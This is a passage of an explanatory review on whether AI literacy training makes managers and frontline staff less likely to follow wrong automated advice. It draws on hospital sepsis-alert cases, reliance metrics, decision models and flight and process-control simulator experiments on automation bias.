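# Does AI literacy training make managers and frontline staff less likely to follow wrong automated advice?

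## What automation bias and AI literacy are, and how each is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit computers. The concern now extends to any workplace with decision aids, which are systems that give a person a score, alert, ranking, draft or recommendation.

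Adam Hart, who has worked as a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's software flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The patient was elderly and her blood pressure was dangerously low. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the sepsis protocol required. Hart found a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and objected that her kidneys were failing and a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them stepped in. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the physician ordered dopamine to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid, while Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses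 are pushing back* reports a slow infusion of fluids instead. The hospital would not comment on the case, but told Scientific American that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it.

Hart avoided a commission error, which means following automated advice that is wrong. A nurse could make that error for two reasons. One is automation bias, where the nurse never looks for a catheter because the alert seems to settle the matter. The other is deference under pressure, which means following a recommendation one doubts because disagreeing is slow or likely to cause trouble or bring blame. A nurse might see the catheter and doubt the order, but start the fluids anyway to avoid a quarrel with a superior. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described such pressure after an alert flagged her leukemia patient for sepsis. She was sure the alert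 was wrong, but *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that hospital rules bound nurses to the protocol and that an override (a recorded decision that departs from the aid's recommendation) needed a physician's approval.

Many employers, and some laws, rely on AI literacy training to prevent commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice. Do managers and frontline staff who have taken such training make these errors less often than similar people who have not? The terms need careful definition because researchers use similar names for several different things they measure.

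### Automation bias, complacency and trust

The standard definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who studied flight automation with NASA. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quote them as saying that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Skitka describes two kinds of resulting error in *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

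One of her experiments shows how researchers measure both errors. Eighty students ran a simulated flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button at points on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the monitor stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%. But they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68, because the monitor was usually correct.

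Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, reports that it occurs when an operator has several jobs at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka argues that her omission errors are more specific than general inattention, since students who were merely inattentive would have missed the six events the monitor did not flag whether or not they had a monitor. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead connect wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, which would make Skitka's omission errors a form of complacency. Both sides treat commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, as automation bias, and these are the errors that the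 question about training concerns.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone may have to rely on a system they trust very little. Trust and reliance also diverged in the flight task. The students guessed that about 82% of the monitor's directives were correct, when 94% were, yet they followed most of the wrong ones.

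Following an automated aid can be reasonable even when its advice turns out to be wrong. A shift manager has good reason to accept a staffing forecast that has long been accurate if she has no better information. She shows automation bias if evidence against the forecast was available and she did not look for it or gave it too little weight.

### AI literacy and the four kinds of training

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill people need to use AI systems, judge their outputs and know their limits. Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, define it as a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI, communicate and collaborate effectively with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They drew 17 competencies from a review of 150 documents and deliberately left out programming.

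Nine of the 17 competencies concern how AI works, such as the steps of machine learning or the fact that some knowledge is always lost when a computer represents the world. The competency closest to Hart's situation is identifying which problems AI handles well and which it handles badly, and using that to decide when to use AI and when to draw on human skill. That is a judgment about types of problem, and none of the 17 names the separate skill of noticing that a particular alert about a particular patient is wrong. Hart could object without knowing about algorithms because he knew about kidneys and looked at the patient. Long and Magerko did not test whether people with these competencies make better decisions, and they offered the framework as a starting point for discussion.

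Organizational AI literacy is AI literacy spread across an organization's roles, together with the routines that let staff act on it. A test of individual knowledge doesn't measure that spread or those routines. In an emergency department, organizational AI literacy would include a charge nurse who knows what the sepsis alert leaves out, and a rule that lets a bedside nurse pause the protocol while a physician checks.

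People call at least four different activities "training", and a finding about one of them does not carry over to the rest.

- Instruction in the tool teaches staff what the screen shows and how to respond. Every student in Skitka's experiment got this, with two short practice runs.
- Instruction in how AI works covers data, models and prediction. Long and Magerko found that most research on AI education in schools and universities concentrated here.
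- Warnings tell people that aids make mistakes and that users tend to follow them anyway. In a second experiment Skitka told one group that they could verify the monitor's directives and another that they must. Only a third group heard about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them.
- Practice at catching errors puts trainees through cases in which some of the advice is wrong, asks them to decide, and then shows them where they went astray.

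A half-day "AI literacy" course might include all four or only the first two, so studies that report an effect of "training" without describing its content are hard to use.

### How researchers calculate reliance

Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, measured as a share of the cases in which it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the aid when it is right, measured as a share of the cases in which it is right. The two rates therefore have different denominators. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and departing from wrong advice.

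Suppose an aid gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. Before a course, staff follow 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. After the course, they follow 66 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Assume too that staff always decide correctly when they reject wrong advice and always err when they reject right advice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
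| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 66 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 17.5% |
| Agreement with the aid (of 100) | 88 | 74 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 78 |

Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but staff now make six more mistakes per hundred cases than before. The course prevented four mistakes on wrong advice and caused ten on right advice. Staff now do slightly worse than if they had accepted every recommendation without reading it, which would have given 80 correct decisions.

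The general relation is short. If *a* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × fall in over-reliance − *a* × rise in under-reliance.

With *a* at 0.8, a one-point rise in under-reliance lowers accuracy four times as much as a one-point fall in over-reliance raises it. A 20-point fall in over-reliance therefore improves accuracy only if under-reliance rises by less than 5 points, and in the example it rises by 12.5. If the aid were right in only 60 cases out of 100, the same changes in behaviour would leave accuracy about the same. Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal, which they rarely are. If following a wrong recommendation does more than two and a half times the harm of rejecting a right one, the staff in the table have improved even though their accuracy fell. This calculation is possible only when a study reports both rates.

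Many studies do not report both over-reliance and under-reliance. Among their 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis counted 13 that reported over-reliance and only eight that reported under-reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which doesn't show which kind of mistake people made. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure distinguishes good advice from bad. An employer who saw only the agreement row of the table, where the figure falls from 88 to 74, might well conclude that staff had begun to think for themselves, but the fall alone doesn't show whether they were rejecting good advice or bad.

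Simple counts also include people whom the advice did not influence. A nurse who would have ordered fluids anyway counts as over-reliant when she follows a wrong alert to order them. To separate influence from coincidence, experimenters ask participants to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They can then calculate how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a sequence of this kind. However, deciding before seeing the advice is itself a known remedy for over-reliance. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which means a change to the task that makes people think first. At work the alert usually comes first, so these experiments may show less over-reliance than the same people would show on a ward or in an office.

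All these measures assume that the aid gives an answer a person can accept or reject. For numerical answers, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the aid's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. A manager who estimates 10, sees 20 and settles on 15 has moved half way. Reliance on text from a language model is harder to measure, because a user may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and then ask again. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose comparing users' drafts with their final text, planting errors in controlled studies and tracking whether users verify what they read. When the results of advice take time to appear, they recommend following up with people days or weeks later.

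### Self-rated literacy and self-reported checking

People's own ratings of how well they understand AI, or how carefully they check its output, do not measure reliance, though they are much easier to collect. Self-rated literacy may rise after a course simply because the course taught the terms used in the questionnaire, and confident people are not necessarily careful. A knowledge test is a stronger measure, but it still doesn't show how people respond when an alert appears on a busy shift. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers mostly record users' skill with AI as a one-time self-report, and that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

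A worse problem with reports of checking is that people misremember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated scenarios with planted automation failures and then describe how they had reached their decisions. The pilots were likely to "remember" cues that would be expected in such a situation but had not been there. They were professionals describing what they had just done, and nothing suggests that they were lying. Office staff asked in a survey whether they usually verify AI output are unlikely to remember more accurately.

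Self-reports can also make people look more passive toward automated advice than they are. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 online participants to select job applicants using scores that appeared to come from an algorithm, and gave some of them scores with a built-in racial bias. About 60% of the people who saw biased scores did not report the bias when asked about it directly. Yet the group that saw biased scores changed more of them than the group that saw unbiased scores.

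### What a study needs to answer the question

A convincing test compares trained staff with similar people who do the same task without the training, preferably with people assigned to the two groups at random. Staff who work through two rounds of cases may do better in the second merely because they saw the aid fail in the first. A study that only compares the same people before and after the course cannot separate that improvement from the effect of the training.

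The test also needs cases in which the researchers know the advice is wrong. They usually have to plant these cases, because an override log from a real office shows that someone disagreed with the advice but not whether they were right. A handful of cases is too few to judge individuals. In the flight task, each person received six wrong directives, so a single mistake changed their measured over-reliance by 17 percentage points.

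Cases where the advice is right matter just as much, and they should appear in roughly the proportion that staff meet at work. Without them, a course that taught staff to distrust all automated advice would get a perfect score. A test in which half the advice is wrong also overstates the value of distrust, as the arithmetic above shows.

Finally, some time has to pass between the course and the test. A test given the same afternoon mostly shows that people can remember a warning about automation bias for a few hours. Employers need to know how staff behave months later, after a long run of correct recommendations. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes over time, and 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers instead of people who do the job.

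## Why staff follow automated recommendations, alone and under institutional pressure

Automation bias and deference under pressure can lead to the same entry in a patient's chart, but they have different causes, only some of which AI literacy training can address.

### Causes in the individual

Checking a recommendation takes effort, which people try to save. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a study of hiring decisions, explains automation bias with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory in which people either examine information systematically (the central route) or rely on quick cues, such as how credible the source seems (the peripheral route). In hiring, an applicant's rank on the recruiter's screen is a very convenient cue. People tend to take the peripheral route when time is short or the information is limited or ambiguous.

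Following automated advice can be a reasoned choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they gain from doing so. Earlier experiments had found that explaining an AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance, and the team suspected this was because checking those explanations took about as much work as the task itself. In five experiments with 731 participants in total, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to read and when correct answers paid more. These results are good grounds for thinking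 that effort and reward matter, but a bonus for solving a maze is very different from the threat of disciplinary action at work.

People may also treat the machine as an authority. Kupfer and colleagues note that users who do not know how reliable a system is may overestimate it and then scrutinize its advice less. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students underestimated their monitor's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong directives. And in some hiring studies, decision makers preferred human colleagues' recommendations to an AI's.

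*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* lists sharing responsibility with the aid as another cause. A worker who sees the aid as a teammate may put in less effort, as people often do when someone else is working on the same task. In flight simulations, making people responsible for their accuracy reduced automation bias, which gives this explanation some support.

Finally, attention drifts when an aid is usually right. An aid that errs in one case in twenty will still give twenty right answers in a row more than a third of the time. After such a run, a user has little reason to keep checking closely, and once she stops, she no longer finds the errors that would change her mind. Drifting attention can affect even people who do check. Kupfer and colleagues point out that some users call up the information they need and then follow the wrong advice anyway. Repeated alerts can have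 the opposite effect. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a paper on the safety of healthcare AI, cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat.

### What fluent text may add

Unlike a risk score or an alert, a language model gives its advice in confident, well-organized prose. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026), which is about scientific publishing, argues that readers cannot judge the reliability of AI-generated work by how it reads, because plausibility is what a generating system produces. The same reasoning applies in an office, where a colleague's muddled memo suggests that the colleague was confused, but a language model can word a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Prose is also slow to check, since each reader has to reconstruct the argument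 before testing it.

There is little evidence that fluency itself has an effect. *VArify* (2026), a paper about software for checking language-model answers in food science, cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualizations. However, that study was about visualizations, not prose.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a more realistic setting, 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final documentation. These counts do not show whether smooth wording persuaded the clinicians, whether they were busy, or whether they would have made the same decision unaided. A later randomized trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in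 treatment failure after 14 days.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), however, reviews an older trial which suggests that fluent text alone doesn't persuade readers. The trial tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Physicians with access to the model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. If fluent text were enough to persuade readers, the physicians with access should have scored much closer to 92%. But they may have asked the model worse questions than the researchers did.

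Fluent writing is a plausible reason people over-rely on AI advice, but neither the study with the Kenyan reviewers nor the GPT-4 trial estimates how much over-reliance it causes. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong answer, one in polished prose and the other as a bare label, and neither study made that comparison.

### Pressure from the institution

A heavy workload makes it harder for staff to find time to check automated recommendations. A benefits officer with 60 applications to decide in an eight-hour day would have eight minutes for each. If reviewing a file properly takes 15 minutes, every check uses the time for nearly two applications. She may know that the system makes mistakes and still approve its summary.

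Sebin and Karaman Sebin warn that an AI system can leave clinicians with verification work they have neither the time nor the authority to do. They cite research on oversight, according to which a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge to judge the advice, the mental space to think about it, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A course can supply the knowledge, but the other conditions depend on staffing, rules and job design.

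Targets can penalize staff for rejecting automated advice, even when they are right to reject it. If a hospital scored its wards on the share of sepsis alerts that led to fluids within an hour, Adam Hart's refusal would count as a failure. If head office grades a store manager on how closely her rota matches the staffing forecast, she can improve her grade by following a forecast she knows is wrong.

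Some rules require staff to give reasons only when they disagree with automated advice. At Melissa Beebe's hospital in Sacramento, a nurse needed a physician's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol but did not have to explain following it. Such a rule takes up the dissenter's time and creates a record with her name on it that someone can bring up later if she is wrong. An employer could ask for a short reason in both cases, but that would add work to every decision, including the great majority in which the automated advice is right.

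Colleagues may also influence whether staff check automated advice. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which workers adjust their habits to what they see others do. Making unverified use of AI visible raised over-reliance until hardly anyone checked, while making verification highly visible led nearly everyone to check. The simulation rests on assumed behaviour rather than workplace data, so it shows only that habits could spread this way.

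### The moral crumple zone

When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the human's expense.

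One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly measured how much cooling water was left, so operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

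Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recover. American coverage focused on their confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Certification rules also made it easier to blame the pilots. Under those rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a bad handover can only be attributed to the pilot.

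Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction. The press also learned of the accidents late, after investigators had spent months on the case and assigned fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones, in which operators take the blame for a system's failure, are most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident.

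Elish studied how the press and the public assign blame after accidents, and her cases do not establish that fear of blame makes staff follow automated advice. The operators at Three Mile Island took the blame for overriding an automatic system. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the backup driver might face charges, and her fault would have been failing to step in. A worker who expects blame for every error she lets through has a reason to check more carefully. Fear of blame would push her to follow the system only if she expected more blame for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly accepting its advice, and Elish did not compare the two.

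### A model of the decision to check

A simple model helps to separate these causes. Suppose a worker checks a recommendation when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and *d* is the chance that checking would find the error. *L* is the loss she would personally suffer if the error got through, and *c* is the burden on her of checking. The numbers below are invented to show how the terms interact, and the units are arbitrary.

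| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | *p* × *d* × *L* | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 5 | 3 | No |
| A warning raises *p* only | 0.08 | 0.6 | 100 | 5 | 4.8 | No |
| Practice raises *d* only | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Training raises both | 0.08 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Training raises both, but workload doubles *c* | 0.08 | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 6.4 | No |

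With these numbers, a course that only warns staff about errors, or only makes them better at finding errors, doesn't get a worker to check the advice. A course that does both does. If her employer then doubles her caseload, which doubles the burden of each check, she goes back to accepting the advice, even though she remembers everything she learned. The maze experiments support the roles of *c* and *L*, since people relied less on wrong answers when checking was easier and when they were paid more for accuracy.

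Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) work out a fuller version in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They write the net value of checking to the worker as

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*_v(*s*).

Here 1 − *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI is wrong, *φ*(*s*) is the chance that an effort *s* finds the error, and *C*_v(*s*) is the cost of that effort. They correspond to *p*, *d* and *c*. The expression in square brackets replaces *L*. It is the difference to the worker between success (*b*) and failure (*ℓ*), multiplied by the chance that she gets the task right when she redoes it, minus the cost of redoing it. Finding an error means redoing the task, so someone who is slow or bad at the task gains less from looking.

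The employer weighs the stakes and costs differently from the worker. In one illustrative setting that Huang and colleagues use, the gap between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only three tenths of the worker's costs. Workers may then skip checks that their employer would want, without making any error of reasoning. The word "bias" fits this behavior awkwardly. It still meets the definition of automation bias, but correcting the worker's beliefs would not change it.

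Their analysis also shows that a small difference in ability can move a worker from checking the AI's output to accepting it unread, because she checks only if the benefit outweighs the effort. The same course could therefore have a large effect in an office where most staff are close to the level of ability at which checking becomes worthwhile, and no effect in one where they are far below it. For some workers, getting better at verification also makes it attractive to hand over more of the task to the AI, which leaves the institution worse off.

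### The decision to override

A worker who checks the advice and finds something wrong still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose she is 60% sure that the aid is wrong, and that she faces a penalty of 10 for a wrong acceptance and 20 for a wrong override, again in invented units. Her expected penalty is 0.6 × 10 = 6 if she follows the aid and 0.4 × 20 = 8 if she overrides it, so she follows the advice even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

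In general, if *q* is her confidence that the aid is wrong, *A* the cost to her of a wrong acceptance and *O* the cost of a wrong override, she overrides only when

*q* > *O* / (*A* + *O*).

In this example, she must be more than two-thirds sure that the aid is wrong before she overrides it. If both mistakes were equally bad for her, anything above 50% would be enough. Training could help her judge the evidence better. At 70% confidence, her expected loss is 7 if she follows the aid and 6 if she overrides it, so she overrides. But if every override also requires a written justification that adds 2 to her loss, overriding rises to 8 and she follows the aid.

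A worker who defers under pressure seriously doubts the automated advice but follows it anyway. She has done everything a course on automation bias would ask of her and still makes a commission error. With automation bias, the failure comes earlier, before she has any serious doubt. An employer could distinguish the two by asking staff for a private judgment, without consequences, before they record the official decision. If the private judgments are right but the official decisions follow the wrong advice, more teaching about AI will not help much. An experiment in which anonymous volunteers face no penalty for disagreeing can measure automation bias, but it leaves out most of what produces deference.

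Institutional pressure can lead to automation bias. A worker who knows she will end up following the automated advice gains nothing by checking it, since finding an error would not save her from the loss. After some months she may stop checking. Her behaviour then looks the same as automation bias, although it began with the employer's rules.

### What training can change, and when following is rational

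Training can change *p*, *d* and *q*, the worker's beliefs and skills. It can also lower *c* somewhat, because practised people check faster. The employer sets most of *c* through caseloads, access to information and the choice of software, and much of *L*, *A* and *O* through targets, paperwork and the treatment of mistakes.

Training can help more if it teaches staff where errors are likely. Suppose the aid errs in 5% of cases overall, but in 21% of one recognizable fifth of the cases and in 1% of the rest. A worker who cannot tell the two groups apart expects a benefit of 3 from checking any case, which is less than *c*, so she never checks. A worker who can tell them apart expects a benefit of 0.21 × 0.6 × 100 = 12.6 from checking a case in the risky fifth, which exceeds *c* even after the caseload has doubled it to 10. She examines 84% of the errors by checking only that fifth, though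 at her present skill she would catch only 60% of the errors she examined.

There is a serious objection to treating agreement with an aid as a problem at all. If the aid is better than the worker, following it is often the rational choice even when she disagrees. Take a yes-or-no question that the aid gets right 95% of the time and the worker 85% of the time, with mistakes that are independent of each other. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is the one in error is

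(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.23.

She should defer, and a course that taught her to trust her own judgment would do harm, as would one that exaggerated the error rate. If the aid in the table errs in 5% of cases but a trained worker believes the figure is 8%, she will spend 5 on checks worth only 4 to her. Both risks are realistic. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which tests and mechanical scoring clearly outperformed the intuitive decisions of personnel staff. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

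The objection is weaker when the worker has information that the aid lacks, as Hart did after seeing a dialysis catheter. The 23% figure assumes the worker's usual 85% accuracy. If a fact like the catheter makes her 99% reliable on the case in front of her, the same calculation gives about an 84% chance that the aid is wrong. She would still follow the aid if a wrong override were more than about five times as bad for her as a wrong acceptance.

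## Flight and process-control simulators: the first tests of training

Researchers first tested training against automation bias in simulators, where they could plant failures and record how each person responded. The participants were professional pilots and university students, who used simple aids that announced events or diagnosed faults.

### Accountability for results

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues also studied accountability, the expectation that you will have to answer for what you do. The flight task with 80 students suggests why it might matter. Among students who had the automated monitor, those who felt more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility also tended to follow more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). But they reported this feeling after the task, so some may only have been describing how they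 had just behaved.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), had pilots fly simulated flights in a glass cockpit, where computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots could make both omission and commission errors. Holding them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety at work, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had checked it more and made fewer errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments without one causing the other.

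Students have no such habit, and accountability did make a difference for them. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students in a simulated flight task which part of their performance they would have to answer for. According to Kupfer and colleagues, automation bias was reduced when students were responsible for overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were responsible for response speed or tracking the moving target.

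The difference makes sense because students who must answer for tracking have good reason to watch the target and let the monitor check the gauges. A benefits office that grades its officers on cases closed per day likewise makes them accountable for something that competes with checking. Even accountability for the right thing may not be enough, since a notice about responsibility did not increase checking when Kupfer and colleagues tested it on people selecting job applicants.

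### A second crew member, a prompt and a warning

Skitka's next experiment compared several remedies. It used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive from the monitor.

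The participants also received one of three instructions. Some were told they could verify the monitor's directives, some were told they must, and the rest were told they must and were warned about omission and commission errors. As in the earlier task, all participants had six chances to make each kind of error.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed (average, of 6) | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
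| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 55% |
| Warning about automation bias, plus "you must verify" | 2.59 | 43% |

Skitka found that the warned group followed significantly fewer wrong directives than either of the others. The order to verify made no reliable difference by itself, and neither did the on-screen prompt or the second crew member. None of the remedies changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In the published version of the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error. A parallel study with professional pilots used only two-person crews, so it could show that automation bias persisted in a crew, but not whether a pilot flying alone would have done worse.

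Training reduced commission errors in this experiment, but there are good reasons not to make too much of the result. The warned students still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives, minutes after hearing exactly what mistake to avoid. Their over-reliance was 21 percentage points lower than that of students told only that they could verify, but part of this difference may have come from being ordered to verify. Compared with students who received that order without the warning, their over-reliance was 12 points lower.

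Skitka does not report how often each group ignored correct directives. In her first experiment, about 94% of the monitor's directives were right. If the monitor was as accurate in this one, even a 21-point fall in over-reliance would improve accuracy only if under-reliance rose by less than about 1.3 points. Students who checked a correct directive would have found it correct, so they probably rarely ignored one out of distrust. But checking takes time, and a gauge that needed a response went back to normal after ten seconds, so students who checked could have responded too late.

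The warning may have reduced only the error of following wrong directives because a directive appears on the screen, which can remind a student of what she has just learned. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts her. She has to keep checking the gauges while nothing seems to be happening, and a few minutes of instruction may not keep her doing that for long. The experiment did not test this explanation, but later simulator studies found the same split between responding to an aid's advice and monitoring when the aid was silent.

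Skitka also tested whether people overlook the evidence against a wrong directive, or see it and trust the computer anyway. She gave participants written scenarios about an airplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. Each scenario stated how reliable the two sources were (99%, 80% or 50%). With both sources equally visible, people showed no general preference for the computer. In the airplane scenario, they followed the more reliable source. In the other two, where one source recommended acting and the other doing nothing, they leaned toward acting when it carried little risk or inaction might be dangerous. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges. She found this encouraging because training or better displays could get them to look.

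### Practice with an aid that fails

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried a different kind of training, in which people experienced real failures of an automated aid during practice. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, the aid raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis. Participants could accept the diagnosis or check it first by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. Because the computer logged every click, the researchers could measure checking separately from the decision to follow the aid.

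Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had the aid give some trainees false diagnoses during practice and told the others only that it might fail. In the later test, trainees who had met false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system any more often between alarms. Only 21% of the 24 participants, about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is too few for a useful comparison of wrong decisions between the groups.

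The next experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), reversed the type of failure used in training. Engineering students practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults but diagnosed the rest correctly. A comparison group practised with a perfect aid. The researchers told both groups that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

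Students whose aid had missed faults during practice looked at more information while the system seemed healthy, making about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 in the comparison group. When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 18% of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the comparison group. By the second miss the gap had almost closed, with 18% of the trained students and 22% of the comparison group failing to notice. The comparison group had evidently learned from one miss in the test what the others had learned in practice. The benefit of the training was that students learned this before the first miss in the test, since in a real control room the first miss could be the one that does the damage.

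The training did not reduce commission errors. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, and when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of all participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, the aid had missed two faults during the test for every participant, and two more in practice for the trained group. Participants had learned that the alarm could fail to sound, but most did not conclude that the diagnoses might be wrong too.

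Jürgen Sauer and colleagues later tested the same question with 45 people and a longer delay. Each trainee spent three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, one that sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or one that sometimes missed them. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, misdiagnosed faults led to far more errors than missed ones. Trust in the aid also differed between the groups after training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

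So practice with either missed faults or wrong diagnoses did not prepare people for the other kind of failure. For an employer worried about commission errors, the relevant practice cases are those where the aid gives a confident wrong answer.

The best evidence that such cases reduce commission errors comes from a larger experiment with 88 engineering students, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was false. Everyone then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, who first described the experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), note that all the students had completed a four-hour practice session, passed a skills test and been warned to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it.

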